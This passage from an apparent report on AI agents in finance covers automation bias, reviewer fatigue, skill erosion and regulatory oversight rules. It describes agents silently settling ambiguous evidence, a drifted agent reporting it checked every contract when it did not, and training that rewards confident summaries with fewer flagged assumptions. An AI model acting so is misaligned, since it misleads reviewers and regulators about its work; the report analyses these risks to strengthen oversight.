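The 10 per cent row in the table is a guess at how often a reviewer would notice a silent resolution, but there is good reason to expect a low rate. For the $45,000 December bill in the earlier example, the reviewer sees an invoice and an entry that are both dated December and have matching amounts. The entry looks correct and may be. Nothing on the screen indicates that the team might have finished in January, so the reviewer has to think of that possibility unprompted.

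Checking it would also take longer than three minutes, and might take 20 if the reviewer has to call the project manager. At 20 minutes each, 1,200 items would need 400 hours of review a day, or 50 reviewers. Perhaps only 60 of those items involved a real choice between readings. If the agent had marked them, checking them would take 20 hours, or 2.5 reviewers. Without the marks, reviewers must either treat every item as doubtful or guess which ones to check.

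The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people who rely on automated systems can act on incorrect advice or overlook problems that the system fails to flag. A reviewer who misses a silent resolution makes the second kind of error. Experiments more often measure the first, because it is easy to show people a wrong suggestion and count how many follow it. The detection rates below are therefore an imperfect guide to how often reviewers would catch a problem in an entry that looks fine.

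### How attention fails

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when available evidence shows it is wrong. It can affect the first item a reviewer looks at. Loss of vigilance develops more slowly, and it gets worse as the agent makes fewer errors. Patrick Hall of George Washington University's business school told American Banker, in *Another potential AI problem*, that if nothing is ever wrong, "your brain will tune out". A reviewer who checks 160 items a day from an agent that gets one in 1,000 wrong will come across an error about every six working days. If the agent improves to one in 10,000, that interval grows to about three months.

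The accounts can become more accurate even if the reviewer catches a smaller share of the errors. Suppose the agent's error rate falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and the reviewer, now bored, spots 20 per cent of errors instead of 70. The errors that get through fall from 3.6 to about one per 1,200 items. But nearly all the protection now comes from the agent, and the reviewer is a weak second defence for a bank that relies on one. This matters most if the rare remaining error is expensive.

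Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software, asked 230 US bank professionals which human factor posed the greatest risk to their AI safety framework. Automation bias was the most common answer, at 34 per cent, ahead of badly aligned incentives at 27 per cent, American Banker reported. The survey recorded bankers' concerns and didn't measure how often reviewers defer to AI.

### Experiments outside finance

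Medicine has some of the clearest experiments, because researchers can know the right answer to a case. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms with AI suggestions, and 12 of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Among inexperienced readers, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent when the suggestion was wrong. Very experienced readers did much better, but their share still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent, which means they got more than half of those cases wrong.

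The same paper describes a study by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the medical advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made readers less accurate under either label. So part of the problem is bad advice in general, and an accountant might do just as badly reviewing a confident colleague's wrong entry as reviewing an AI's.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a smaller effect in pathology. In 560 assessments, medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample and then saw an AI's estimate. They switched to the AI's side of a 25 per cent threshold in 67 cases. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 of these and overturned a correct judgement in 38, about 7 per cent of all assessments. Since that total includes assessments where the AI was right, wrong advice must have misled the experts more than 7 per cent of the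 time. Time pressure did not make them abandon correct judgements more often, but it made the resulting errors larger. If the same holds in accounting, a reviewer with 48 seconds per item might not be misled more often than one with three minutes, but would make larger errors when misled.

Many of the alarming results on automation bias come from people with little reason to care about the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Several of the nine used paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. Other studies of experts doing such tasks did find bias, but the evidence was much weaker. Training may also matter. In *What is Human in Judgment?*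 (2026), cadets at West Point, the US military academy, followed wrong AI advice at a rate of 3.9 per cent, compared with 9.0 per cent for the general public.

The online workers' results probably overstate what would happen in a well-run finance department, where the accountants who review entries are experts on a familiar task. But wrong suggestions often misled the radiologists, who were also experts on a familiar task. Knowing the job also doesn't make corrections any easier. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants corrected fewer of an AI's errors when a correction took extra effort. In accounting software, approving an entry may take one click, while rejecting it means working out the right treatment and explaining it.

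### Bankers and auditors

The most relevant experiment for bank staff is reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), from the European Commission's research centre. The researchers recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, 705 of them in banking and the rest in human resources. Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a loan or a job. The applicants were real people who had earlier done arithmetic and played a lending game for money, and the professionals earned more if the person they chose had performed well or repaid more.

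One group of professionals saw grades from an AI that favoured men and Germans. Another saw grades from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had no AI. The researchers told the professionals which kind of AI they had, but those with the discriminatory AI were as likely to follow it as those with the fair one.

Gaudeul and colleagues report that people followed the AI 55 per cent of the time, close to the roughly 50 per cent agreement expected if they had picked one of two applicants at random, so they were not deferring to it blindly. According to EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission's own account of the project, the overseers largely ignored the advice. They failed as a safeguard because they did not reject bad advice more often than good advice. In interviews, participants asked for better guidance on when to override the AI, and said they would put their company's interests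 ahead of their own view of fairness. The experiment tested discrimination, so it doesn't give a detection rate for accounting errors, but it does show that a reviewer who often disagrees with a machine is not necessarily catching its mistakes.

Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* reported on an experiment in which auditors' judgement changed with how sophisticated they believed their data tool to be. The effect disappeared when a supervisor had expressed concern that auditors were missing signs of misstatement. This is mildly encouraging because such a warning is easy to give, though auditors who hear it every month may start to ignore it.

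Other auditors trust AI too little. Earlier research by Commerford and colleagues, described by Holmstrom and Peters in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, found that auditors gave less weight to evidence contradicting a client's figures when it came from an AI system than when the same evidence came from a human specialist. Moone (2026) notes in *How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice* that experienced auditors unfamiliar with AI may be less inclined to accept its output. The Illinois CPA Society (2026) described experiments in which highly experienced auditors ranked data analytics and IT among their weakest skills.

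Distrust of this kind does not offset automation bias, because both can leave errors in the accounts. The same auditor could easily dismiss an AI's valid warning and accept an agent's tidy but wrong entry, since in both cases it is easier to leave the client's figures alone.

### How oversight wears down the overseer

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. The more an automated system can do, the less its human operators practise the work and follow what is going on, so they are least prepared when the system fails and they have to take over. Finance reviewers now have the same problem that pilots and plant operators had then.

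In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper from August, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that good oversight needs sustained attention, an understanding of what the agent has done so far, and skill in the task itself. They argue that supervising an agent gives a person fewer chances to practise any of these, so the supervisor gradually gets worse at supervising.

The first sign is approval fatigue. After enough harmless requests for permission, users get into the habit of saying yes and stop reading them. This limits how much an agent can avoid guessing by asking questions. If the agent in the example asked about 300 of its 1,200 items, the reviewers would probably approve many without reading them properly, including the few that mattered.

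Mitchell and colleagues add a feedback loop that would make matters worse over time:

1. A tired reviewer approves quickly, as long as the agent's explanation reads well.
2. The developer counts these approvals as signs of good work and uses them in training.
3. The next version learns to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim.
4. Reviewers find even less to question, and approve faster still.

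This can happen without any developer intending it, wherever training uses reviewers' approval as a measure of correctness. An agent trained this way would presumably also learn to flag fewer assumptions, since a flagged assumption gives the reviewer a reason to hesitate.

Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes a series of actions that the user has to follow and authorise. They agree that better explanations and logs are necessary, but don't think these will solve the problem, because people rarely read explanations closely and a fluent explanation can increase trust in a wrong answer. Many finance leaders seem to expect more of explanations. In Sage's survey, 71 per cent said they would reject a tool that was 99 per cent accurate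 if it couldn't explain its answers.

Some parts of this argument are better supported than others. Approval fatigue and loss of vigilance are well documented in other fields. The evidence that AI use reduces critical thinking is newer, and some of it is remote from accounting, such as a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The feedback loop is plausible, but the paper does not demonstrate it in any deployed system. Agents could also become accurate enough that a worn-down reviewer does little harm, although that would be a reason to rely on the agent rather than the review.

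### Shortcuts among software developers

Software developers have supervised agents for longer than accountants have, so their habits may be an early sign of what finance reviewers will do. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, mostly experienced programmers, in July and August 2025. Twelve of them used agents daily. The developers put effort into configuring the agent and agreeing a plan with it, but rarely watched it work. Most looked at its reasoning only when something seemed wrong, such as when a task took unusually long.

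When they reviewed the finished code, they relied on four shortcuts. The right-hand column gives a likely equivalent in accounting, which the study did not test:

| Developers' shortcut | Likely equivalent in the monthly close |
|---|---|
| If the plan was good, the work is good | The reviewer reads the agent's close checklist and skips the entries |
| If the tests pass, the code is correct | The accounts balance and the bank reconciles, so the entries must be right |
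| A quick look will show any problem | The reviewer scrolls through the entries for odd amounts |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar matters | A reviewer who doesn't know German sales tax accepts the agent's treatment |

The developers had good reasons for these shortcuts. Several said they understood code less well when they hadn't written it, and one compared reading it to reading someone else's handwriting. They also felt they had to review everything again after each correction, because the agent might have changed something elsewhere. A three-minute review can therefore take six or nine minutes. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness.

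These findings may not carry over to finance. Most of the participants worked at the same technology company as the researchers, and they gave their agents fairly small tasks. Accountants have some advantages over them, since they have standard procedures and often a licence to protect. One developer in the study read and approved every line of serious work, so the shortcuts are not inevitable.

The second shortcut is more dangerous in accounting than in software, though. Good software tests check whether a program does what someone wanted, and a faulty program often fails visibly when people use it. But a ledger can balance whichever treatment the agent chose, as all eight sets of books did in the earlier example.

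The study's support for Mitchell and colleagues is also only partly independent, because Passi is an author of both papers and the position paper repeatedly cites the interviews.

### When reviewers stop objecting

The override rate, the share of an agent's decisions that reviewers change, is an obvious but misleading measure of whether review still works. IDC calls a sustained fall in this rate "the strongest available evidence" that a company can let an AI system work alone. But *AI Workforce Transformation*, by the consultancy Deloitte, warns that oversight can become "ceremonial" and that declining override rates can weaken a company's controls even while the model performs as well as before.

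Both readings can fit the same numbers. Suppose reviewers change 3 per cent of decisions in January and 1 per cent in July:

| | January | July, if the agent improved | July, if the reviewers tired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items that are wrong | 4% | 1.33% | 4% |
| Errors that reviewers correct | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| Override rate | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| Errors left in every 1,200 items | 12 | 4 | 36 |

In July the company can see only the override rate. If it removes the reviewers because that rate has fallen, three times as many errors may already be getting through as in January.

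Besides the override rate, IDC requires accuracy above a threshold, a full audit trail and no corrections of serious errors during the period. But a reviewer who has stopped checking will also correct no serious errors, and if accuracy means agreement with the reviewer, it will rise as the reviewer tires. IDC's example is an agent whose users changed 15 of its 1,240 invoice decisions, a 98.8 per cent agreement rate. That rate would justify giving the agent more autonomy only if the company also knew how many errors the users had missed, for instance by planting some and counting how many got through.

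### Losing the skill to check

The best workplace evidence of lost skill comes from an accounting firm. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied a firm that had for years relied on software for an accounting process. When the firm switched to a less automated product, its accountants found they could no longer carry out the process themselves. One of them said that with automation, "you don't really start to contemplate the deep origin of things".

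Rinta-Kahila and colleagues traced this to a vicious circle. As the accountants relied more on the software, they became complacent. They paid less attention to what the software was doing, did less to maintain their own competence and checked its output less carefully, all of which reduced their skill. Staff and managers can miss such a loss because the work still gets done as long as the software runs, and the firm discovered it only because the software changed.

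Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied one firm, whose software predates today's agents. They also acknowledge that losing a skill is harmless when nobody needs it any more. It becomes a problem when people remain accountable for work they no longer understand, such as an accountant who can still approve a prepayment but can't calculate one.

Junior staff may never acquire the skill at all. Accountants have traditionally learned judgement by preparing routine work and having a senior correct it, and agents now do much of that work. If juniors only supervise, it is unclear who will have the experience to sign an audit opinion in 15 years. *The AI revolution in accounting is real. So is the new risk*, an opinion piece in Accounting Today by a supplier of audit AI, raises much the same question. EY reports that chief accounting officers at some of America's largest companies think the apprenticeship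 model may need rebuilding.

The fear that relying on AI will keep accountants from developing good judgement is reasonable, but there is little direct evidence for it so far. Holmstrom and Peters have proposed experiments in which auditors estimate a bank's loan losses either by hand or by asking an AI. They predict that the AI group will feel less motivated and then show poorer judgement on a later task, but the proposal contains no results. Choi and Xie found that junior accountants accept uncertain output more readily than seniors, which is consistent with the fear. Juniors have less experience, but the finding doesn't show that AI stopped them from gaining it.

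Audit firms seem aware of the risk. In a qualitative study, Seethamraju and Hecimovic found that firms were preparing for complacency and loss of skill by controlling where staff use AI and by training people early in their careers. In a June 2026 survey reported in Accounting Today's *Auditors worry AI undermines professional judgment, trust*, auditors generally trusted first-year staff to use AI only for routine administration, gathering and summarising information, and spotting patterns in data. These firms are not yet putting beginners in charge of agents, but a small company with no senior accountants may have nobody else to put in charge.

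### Manual work was only sampled too

In defense of agents, nobody checked every manual entry either. Managers glanced at the large ones, auditors took samples, and some bookkeeping mistakes stayed in the ledger for years. Software can now examine every entry instead of a sample, as in the journal entry testing that TCS describes. Research from 2022 by Fedyk and colleagues, which Holmstrom and Peters cite, found that audit firms that invested in AI produced better audits at lower fees, though it concerns earlier kinds of AI.

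This reply largely succeeds for errors that leave a trace in the data. Suppose a screening tool examines all 1,200 items, catches 90 per cent of the 12 wrong ones and raises a false alarm on 2 per cent of the rest. It produces about 35 alerts a day. At 20 minutes each, two reviewers can deal with them in just under 12 hours of combined work and have time left over. They would correct far more errors than the two a day they caught by sampling. But the result depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If the tool wrongly flags 10 per cent of the correct items, it produces 130 alerts, which take 43 hours to review, and the queue starts growing again.

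But a person had already handled each manual entry before anyone sampled it. The bookkeeper who posted the December bill might have known that the project was running late, or might have asked. Bookkeepers guess too, so this check was never complete, but sampling added a second one. When an agent prepares the entry, the reviewer may be the first person to think about it.

A screening tool can't replace that knowledge if it reads the same files. It will find duplicate payments and mistyped amounts across the whole population, but it has no reason to flag a December invoice with a matching December entry.

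## What do regulators and professional standards require?

Most rules on audit, broking and banking require a firm to supervise its work, keep records and name the people who answer for the result. Nearly all of these rules predate AI agents, and hardly any require a person to approve each item. A firm can therefore often let an agent work unattended and still comply, if it can show that it tested, monitored and controlled the agent properly.

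### The FRC's guidance for auditors

The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), published in March, is the most detailed text for auditors. ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026) called it a world first for audit regulators and advised auditors to start with the worked examples, because the document takes time to digest.

The FRC defines an agentic system as one that pursues a goal without step-by-step human instruction, though a person may still set the goal, supply information, and review or authorise the work at "control points", the FRC's term for checkpoints. A firm can place a control point after a certain amount of time, when an intermediate result is finished, or before a particular kind of action.

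The FRC sorts the risks to audit quality into three categories:

| Risk | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deficient output | The tool's result is wrong or incomplete | A summary leaves out a disputed contract that the board discussed |
| Misuse of output | The result is sound, but the auditor misreads it or uses it for the wrong purpose | A tool reports which contracts contain leases, and the auditor takes this as a full summary and never looks for other obligations |
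| Non-compliant methodology | The firm's own method relies on the tool more than auditing standards allow | A tool glances at every transaction, and the firm counts each glance as equal to a detailed test |

Poor instructions are one cause of deficient output. The FRC uses the term "ambiguous task specification" for cases where an auditor defines a task so vaguely that the system has too much room for interpretation. Its example is a request to summarise a complex document with no further instructions. The tool may shorten every part by about the same amount, although a few pages matter far more to the audit than the rest.

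This category covers ambiguity in the auditor's request, but not contradictions between the client's documents. The FRC has no separate category for such contradictions, though it deals with part of the problem in a worked example on contracts.

An agent's understanding of its goal can also drift. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent on a long task repeatedly shortens its notes. Suppose an auditor asks an agent to check all 2026 sales contracts for return rights, including any that the client granted by email. The shortened note might read "check 2026 sales contracts for return rights", and the agent would stop opening the emails. The final report could still state that the agent had checked every contract. To guard against drift, the FRC suggests that the system keep a record of the goal and the main intermediate results, and test the final output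 against the original goal.

The FRC groups the ways to prevent or catch deficient output under four headings:

- **System design and development.** The firm sets rules for what the agent may do alone, when it needs authorisation and when it must escalate. It can also split a hard task into smaller ones or have a second model review the first.
- **Certification.** The firm tests the tool for a particular use, including unusual cases and known weaknesses, and may test it again after an update.
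- **Staff education and governance.** Staff learn when the tool is suitable, how to instruct it and how it tends to fail. The firm may require them to use instructions that specialists have written and tested.
- **Human review and oversight.** Review covers the final output, and oversight covers the intermediate steps. The reviewer needs enough expertise to spot errors, and may have to form an independent view to compare with the tool's.

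The FRC recommends preventing misuse through training and a tool that explains its output. It also wants the people who write the firm's audit methods to work with the developers from the start, so that the methodology stays compliant.

### When a firm may review less

The FRC leaves the balance between these four to the firm's professional judgement. If a tool does consistently well in testing and staff know how to use it, the firm may review its output less extensively. Two worked examples differ widely in how much review they require. In one, a tool summarises board minutes, and the auditor must still read the minutes themselves. In the other, a tool reads a client's sales contracts, gives each a risk score and selects those above a threshold for the auditor to test, and nobody has to check each contract's score.

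The FRC also accepts a higher risk of deficient output from an AI procedure if the procedure still reduces the overall risk of a wrong audit opinion more than the alternatives would. Suppose five of a client's 2,000 contracts contain a serious problem. A random sample of 60 has about a 14 per cent chance of including at least one, although auditors usually do better by choosing contracts that look risky. A tool that reads all 2,000, and has an 80 per cent chance of selecting each problem contract, would miss all five in only about one in 3,000 audits if its mistakes were independent. But if the five contracts share an unusual clause that the tool misreads, it will miss them all.

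For unattended work, tests must therefore catch the errors that a reviewer would otherwise have caught. The FRC observes that test results are a good guide to the contract tool's performance in real use because, by default, no person checks each contract. If a firm tests the tool only on clear contracts, it will learn how often the tool makes plain errors, but not how often the tool interprets an ambiguous clause without flagging it. The hypothetical firm in the FRC's example includes deliberately ambiguous contracts in its tests to see whether the tool escalates them. The firm also instructs the tool to ask for human judgement whenever it lacks confidence.

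That instruction works only if the tool can detect its own uncertainty. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, the newest models reliably stopped when a search result hinted at a second matching record, but went ahead when nothing did. A sales contract may likewise give no hint that a later email changed it.

In the FRC's example, an auditor still tests the contracts the tool selects, checks whether the selection fits what the team knows about the client, and watches for signs that the tool has missed something. The audit file lists the selected contracts and the warning signs in each. The FRC does not ask for the file to explain why the tool passed over the other contracts. If the tool resolved an ambiguity without flagging it, that explanation is where it would appear.

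### The American rule on contradictory evidence

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of listed companies. Its supervision standard, AS 1201, makes the partner in charge responsible for the audit. The partner and other supervisors must review the team's work, judge whether the results support the conclusions, and supervise more closely where the risk of serious error is higher. The standard was written for teams of people, so the natural reading is that an agent is a tool and its user must answer to a supervisor for its work.

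AS 1215, the documentation standard, requires the audit file to be clear to an experienced auditor from outside the team and to show who did the work, who reviewed it and when. On significant matters, the file must also include information that contradicts the auditor's final conclusion.

Of the rules in this section, that last requirement comes closest to banning the silent resolution of conflicts between documents. If a contract allows returns but a manager's email calls the sale final, both documents belong in the file if the sale is significant. But the duty covers only information the auditor has identified, and an auditor who reads only an agent's summary may never learn about the contract's return clause.

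### Rules for brokers and banks

FINRA, the American brokerage industry's own regulator, requires each firm under Rule 3110 to have a supervisory system that suits its business. A registered principal (a licensed supervisor) must review the firm's securities transactions, but may concentrate on the risky ones if the system for choosing them is reasonable.

FINRA applies its existing rules to AI. FINRA's *GenAI* lists risks of agents, including acting without human approval and going beyond what the user intended. FINRA invites firms to consider where to put a human in the loop and how to track an agent's actions, but prescribes neither. It also suggests storing the agent's instructions and outputs and recording the model version used. Law firm DLA Piper (2025) concluded that FINRA expects at least some human oversight, adapted quality testing, or both. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA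 executive Greg Ruppert noted that brokers are starting to explore agents that monitor money-laundering alerts, and added that this observation created no new requirements.

In Britain, the FCA relies more on personal responsibility. Under the senior managers regime, a firm must name the senior manager responsible for each important area of its business. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, the FCA can act against the manager, but it must prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard thinks it unlikely that a manager could avoid responsibility by blaming the head of IT, so the manager in charge of financial crime may have to answer for an agent that handles alerts.

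Buying the agent from a supplier does not change this. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, the FCA expects a firm to show that it understands how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates and which controls will work in real time. This could be difficult for many firms. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that suppliers provided 53 per cent of the AI systems that surveyed firms considered most important.

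On 19 October the FCA published 20 short case studies of good and poor practice. Good practice includes clearly defined triggers for escalation and human oversight that is more than box-ticking, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice* (2026). National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reported that some firms had introduced AI tools before deciding who would govern them, and that staff had no clear route for raising problems when they emerged. The FCA stressed that the case studies add no new requirements.

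In a joint DRCF paper, *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), the FCA and the British regulators for data protection, communications and competition recommend clear thresholds for when an agent must get human approval. This is the most direct support for checkpoints from any British regulator, but the regulators state that the paper does not represent policy. They agree that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the legal responsibility of the organisation using it. They add that the data protection regulator's existing rules require traceable logs and meaningful human involvement.

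In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk that cover agents. Financial firms would keep an inventory of their AI and rate each use by its possible impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. They would match human oversight and testing to the rating. An agent that closes alerts by itself would presumably rate high on reliance. The Authority's guidelines are not legally binding, but it considers how well a firm follows them when it assesses the firm's risk.

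Rules on model risk concern whether a bank has good reason to trust a model. In supervisory statement SS1/23, the Bank of England expects banks to have people who did not build a model test whether it works, and to give a senior manager overall responsibility. An American supervisory letter from 2011, SR 11-7, set out a similar idea called "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with enough knowledge, independence and influence to get a model changed. Validators examine the model and a selection of its results, so a bank can follow these rules without anyone approving individual decisions.

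### The EU's oversight duty

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A person must therefore be able to intervene, but need not approve each result. The Act goes further only for certain systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features. For these systems, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

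The Act lists two financial uses as high-risk. One is assessing whether an individual is creditworthy, with an exception for detecting fraud. The other is assessing risk and setting prices for an individual's life or health insurance. The list does not include audit, bookkeeping or handling money-laundering alerts. Article 14 therefore applies to an agent that scores applicants for a €5,000 personal loan but not to one that closes a multinational's books.

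The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026 and August 2027. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, delayed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

None of the rules from these regulators requires a person to approve everything an agent does, but they differ in what they do require:

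| Rules | Main demand on people | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FRC guidance, UK audit | Review as much as the firm judges appropriate | Guidance; the auditing standards bind |
| PCAOB standards, US audit | Review the team's work and answer for it | Binding |
| FINRA Rule 3110, US brokers | Review transactions, with a focus on risk | Binding |
| FCA senior managers regime | Answer for the result and show reasonable steps | Binding |
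| Joint paper by UK regulators | Approve actions above a set threshold | For discussion only |
| Singapore's proposed guidelines | Oversee in proportion to risk | Not legally binding |
| Bank model-risk rules | Test the model independently and answer for its use | Supervisory expectations |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Be able to override and stop the system | Binding from December 2027 for listed high-risk uses |

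### One closed alert

Suppose a British bank's monitoring software flags a company that has deposited £46,000 in cash over three weeks in July. The bank's file lists the business as "catering". If the company sells food at festivals, cash takings in July are normal. If it runs office canteens, its clients would pay by bank transfer, and the cash has no obvious source. The company's account-opening form mentions two canteens, and its website shows a festival stall. The AI agent reviewing the alert decides that this is a festival business, writes "cash deposits consistent with customer's business" and closes the alert.

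British money-laundering regulations require the bank to check that transactions fit what it knows about the customer and the customer's business. The bank must also keep enough records to reconstruct the transactions, generally until five years after the relationship with the customer ends. The regulations do not specify what a note closing an alert must contain, so the agent's one-line note might satisfy the record-keeping rule even though it leaves out the only decision that mattered.

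They do not require a person to have looked at this alert either. An employee who has reasonable grounds to suspect money laundering must report it to the bank's nominated officer, who must consider the report and decide whether to inform the National Crime Agency. The officer considers only the reports that arrive, so when the agent closes the alert, the case does not reach the one named person the law requires to consider it. It is also unclear how the test of reasonable grounds applies when no employee has read the file.

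In the United States, the file could contain even less, because banks do not have to document a decision not to report suspicious activity. FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit, and the federal banking regulators stated this in October 2025. Banks still need a designated compliance officer and independent testing of their controls. But a tester who finds no reasons in the file can only redo the analysis, and may well interpret the activity the same way the agent did.

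A new EU anti-money-laundering regulation will apply from July 2027. It will allow banks to use AI for decisions but will require meaningful human intervention when a bank decides whether to take on or keep a customer, or changes how closely it checks one. It does not mention closing an alert, which leaves the customer's position unchanged.

Rules mostly require human involvement where a decision could harm the person it concerns, for example by denying them a loan or an account. The company in this example has no reason to complain that the bank closed the alert about it, and if the cash came from crime, the victims will never see the file.

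The bank still has to persuade the FCA that its managers took reasonable steps, and for that the one-line note is probably too little. A more useful file would look like this:

| Question | The agent's note | A file that someone could check |
|---|---|---|
| What does the company do? | "Customer's business" | The form lists two office canteens, and the website shows a festival stall |
| What did the agent assume? | Nothing stated | That the cash came from festival sales |
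| What supports the assumption? | Nothing stated | The season and the website, but no festival booking or till record |
| What if the assumption is wrong? | Nothing stated | The £46,000 has no known source, and the case should go to an investigator |
| Which system made the decision? | "Closed by agent" | The model version, its instructions and the bank's policy on that date |
| Who was responsible? | Nobody named | The person who reviewed the alert, or the manager who allowed the agent to close alerts of this kind |

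Under the last row, the bank can either have a person look at this alert or have a manager decide in advance which kinds of alert the agent may close alone. The second option is defensible if the manager allowed the agent to close only alerts whose documents agree. This alert would then have gone to a person, because the form and the website indicated different businesses.

### Do the existing rules suffice?

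The FCA considers existing rules sufficient for now. According to Legal 500, its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told MPs on 13 October that the regulator was not yet asking for new powers over AI. Many firms agree. Most participants at three roundtables in late 2025 saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI, according to the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026).

A good argument for this view is that what counts as a reasonable step depends on the circumstances, so the duty becomes more demanding as agents take over more of the work. A manager who let an agent close thousands of alerts without recording its assumptions would struggle to call that reasonable, even though no rule mentions agents. A stricter rule could also backfire. If the law required a person to approve every closed alert, bank staff would probably rush the approvals, a problem that already weakens human review.

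The opposing view is that these rules assume people make the decisions. The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), led by executive director Sheldon Mills, considers what could change by 2030. It describes five roles for people, according to Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026), ranging from an operator, whom AI assists on request, to an observer, who monitors AI as it carries out approved actions. The senior managers regime works well where AI supports human decisions but comes under strain as AI becomes more autonomous, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026). Mills told Health & Protection that the framework was designed for "decisions made by people, approved by people". The review's recommendations include monitoring the move to autonomous models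 and adapting the rules accordingly.

Speed is part of the problem. Suppose the bank's agent closes 5,000 alerts a month and its manager reads a monthly report. If an update makes the agent treat every catering company as a cash business, it could apply that reading to a whole month's alerts before the manager sees the report. A manager of 20 human analysts might also wait a month for a report, but the analysts would be unlikely to all adopt the same wrong reading at once. In the *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of a Bank of England advisory group warned that speed, autonomy and shared dependencies can cause related failures within and between firms, and suggested automatic cut-offs for the riskiest uses.

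Some firms at the Bank's roundtables shared these doubts, though they supported the current rules. Several participants said that the traditional way of validating a model, by understanding how its inputs lead to its outputs, would not be sustainable as agents spread. They also questioned whether keeping a human in the loop remains workable, and wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system can do.

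Managers also have little advance guidance on what will count as reasonable. BCLP lawyer David Rundle (2026) complained that the FCA's October case studies did little to clarify what the regulator expects.

On balance, the existing rules adequately establish who answers for the closed alert, but they do much less to ensure that anyone can discover the agent had a choice. Only the American audit standard directly requires the file to include contradictory evidence, and it applies only to significant matters that an auditor has noticed. A duty to record any choice between interpretations that changes the outcome would close much of this gap without requiring a person to approve every alert.

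The FCA plans to extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near misses, Legal 500 reported. That should help with failures that firms notice, but the bank in this example would have nothing to report, because its records show an ordinary alert that the agent closed on time.

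## What has happened to licences, liability and trust so far?

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly known case of a professional losing a licence because an agent picked one of two readings without flagging the choice. A wrong choice of this kind becomes public only if somebody notices it. The AI failures that have made firms lose money or standing mostly involve invented sources, which an outsider can discover by trying to look them up.

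How closely a case matches the problem of unflagged choices depends on whether an AI agent worked over several steps, whether a checkpoint was missing rather than just ineffective, and whether the AI settled an ambiguity without flagging it. No known case in audit, finance, compliance or law clearly meets all three conditions.

### Deloitte's refund

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the system it uses to penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000, CFO Dive reported. Deloitte's report, published in July 2025, cited academic papers that do not exist and contained a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment, according to Fortune (2025). Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, spotted the errors and alerted journalists. In an email, a deputy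 secretary at the department called the allegations serious and asked Deloitte for an answer the same day.

Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000, about 22 per cent of the price. Its revised report disclosed the use of a "tool chain" based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to Briefly's *Deloitte is giving the Australian government a partial refund*, which relays Business Insider's reporting. The July version had not mentioned AI. The department had licensed the tool chain and hosted it on its own cloud systems, but Deloitte still bore the cost of the errors.

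A tool chain links several pieces of software, so Deloitte may have used more than a chat window. It is unclear from the description whether the system chose its own steps, as an agent does. Deloitte's staff could have looked up the references before delivering the report, and so could the department before publishing it, so the existing checks were ineffective. The errors were clear-cut because the report cited papers that did not exist. This kind of consultancy needs no licence, so the penalty was purely commercial.

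### A rule that did not exist

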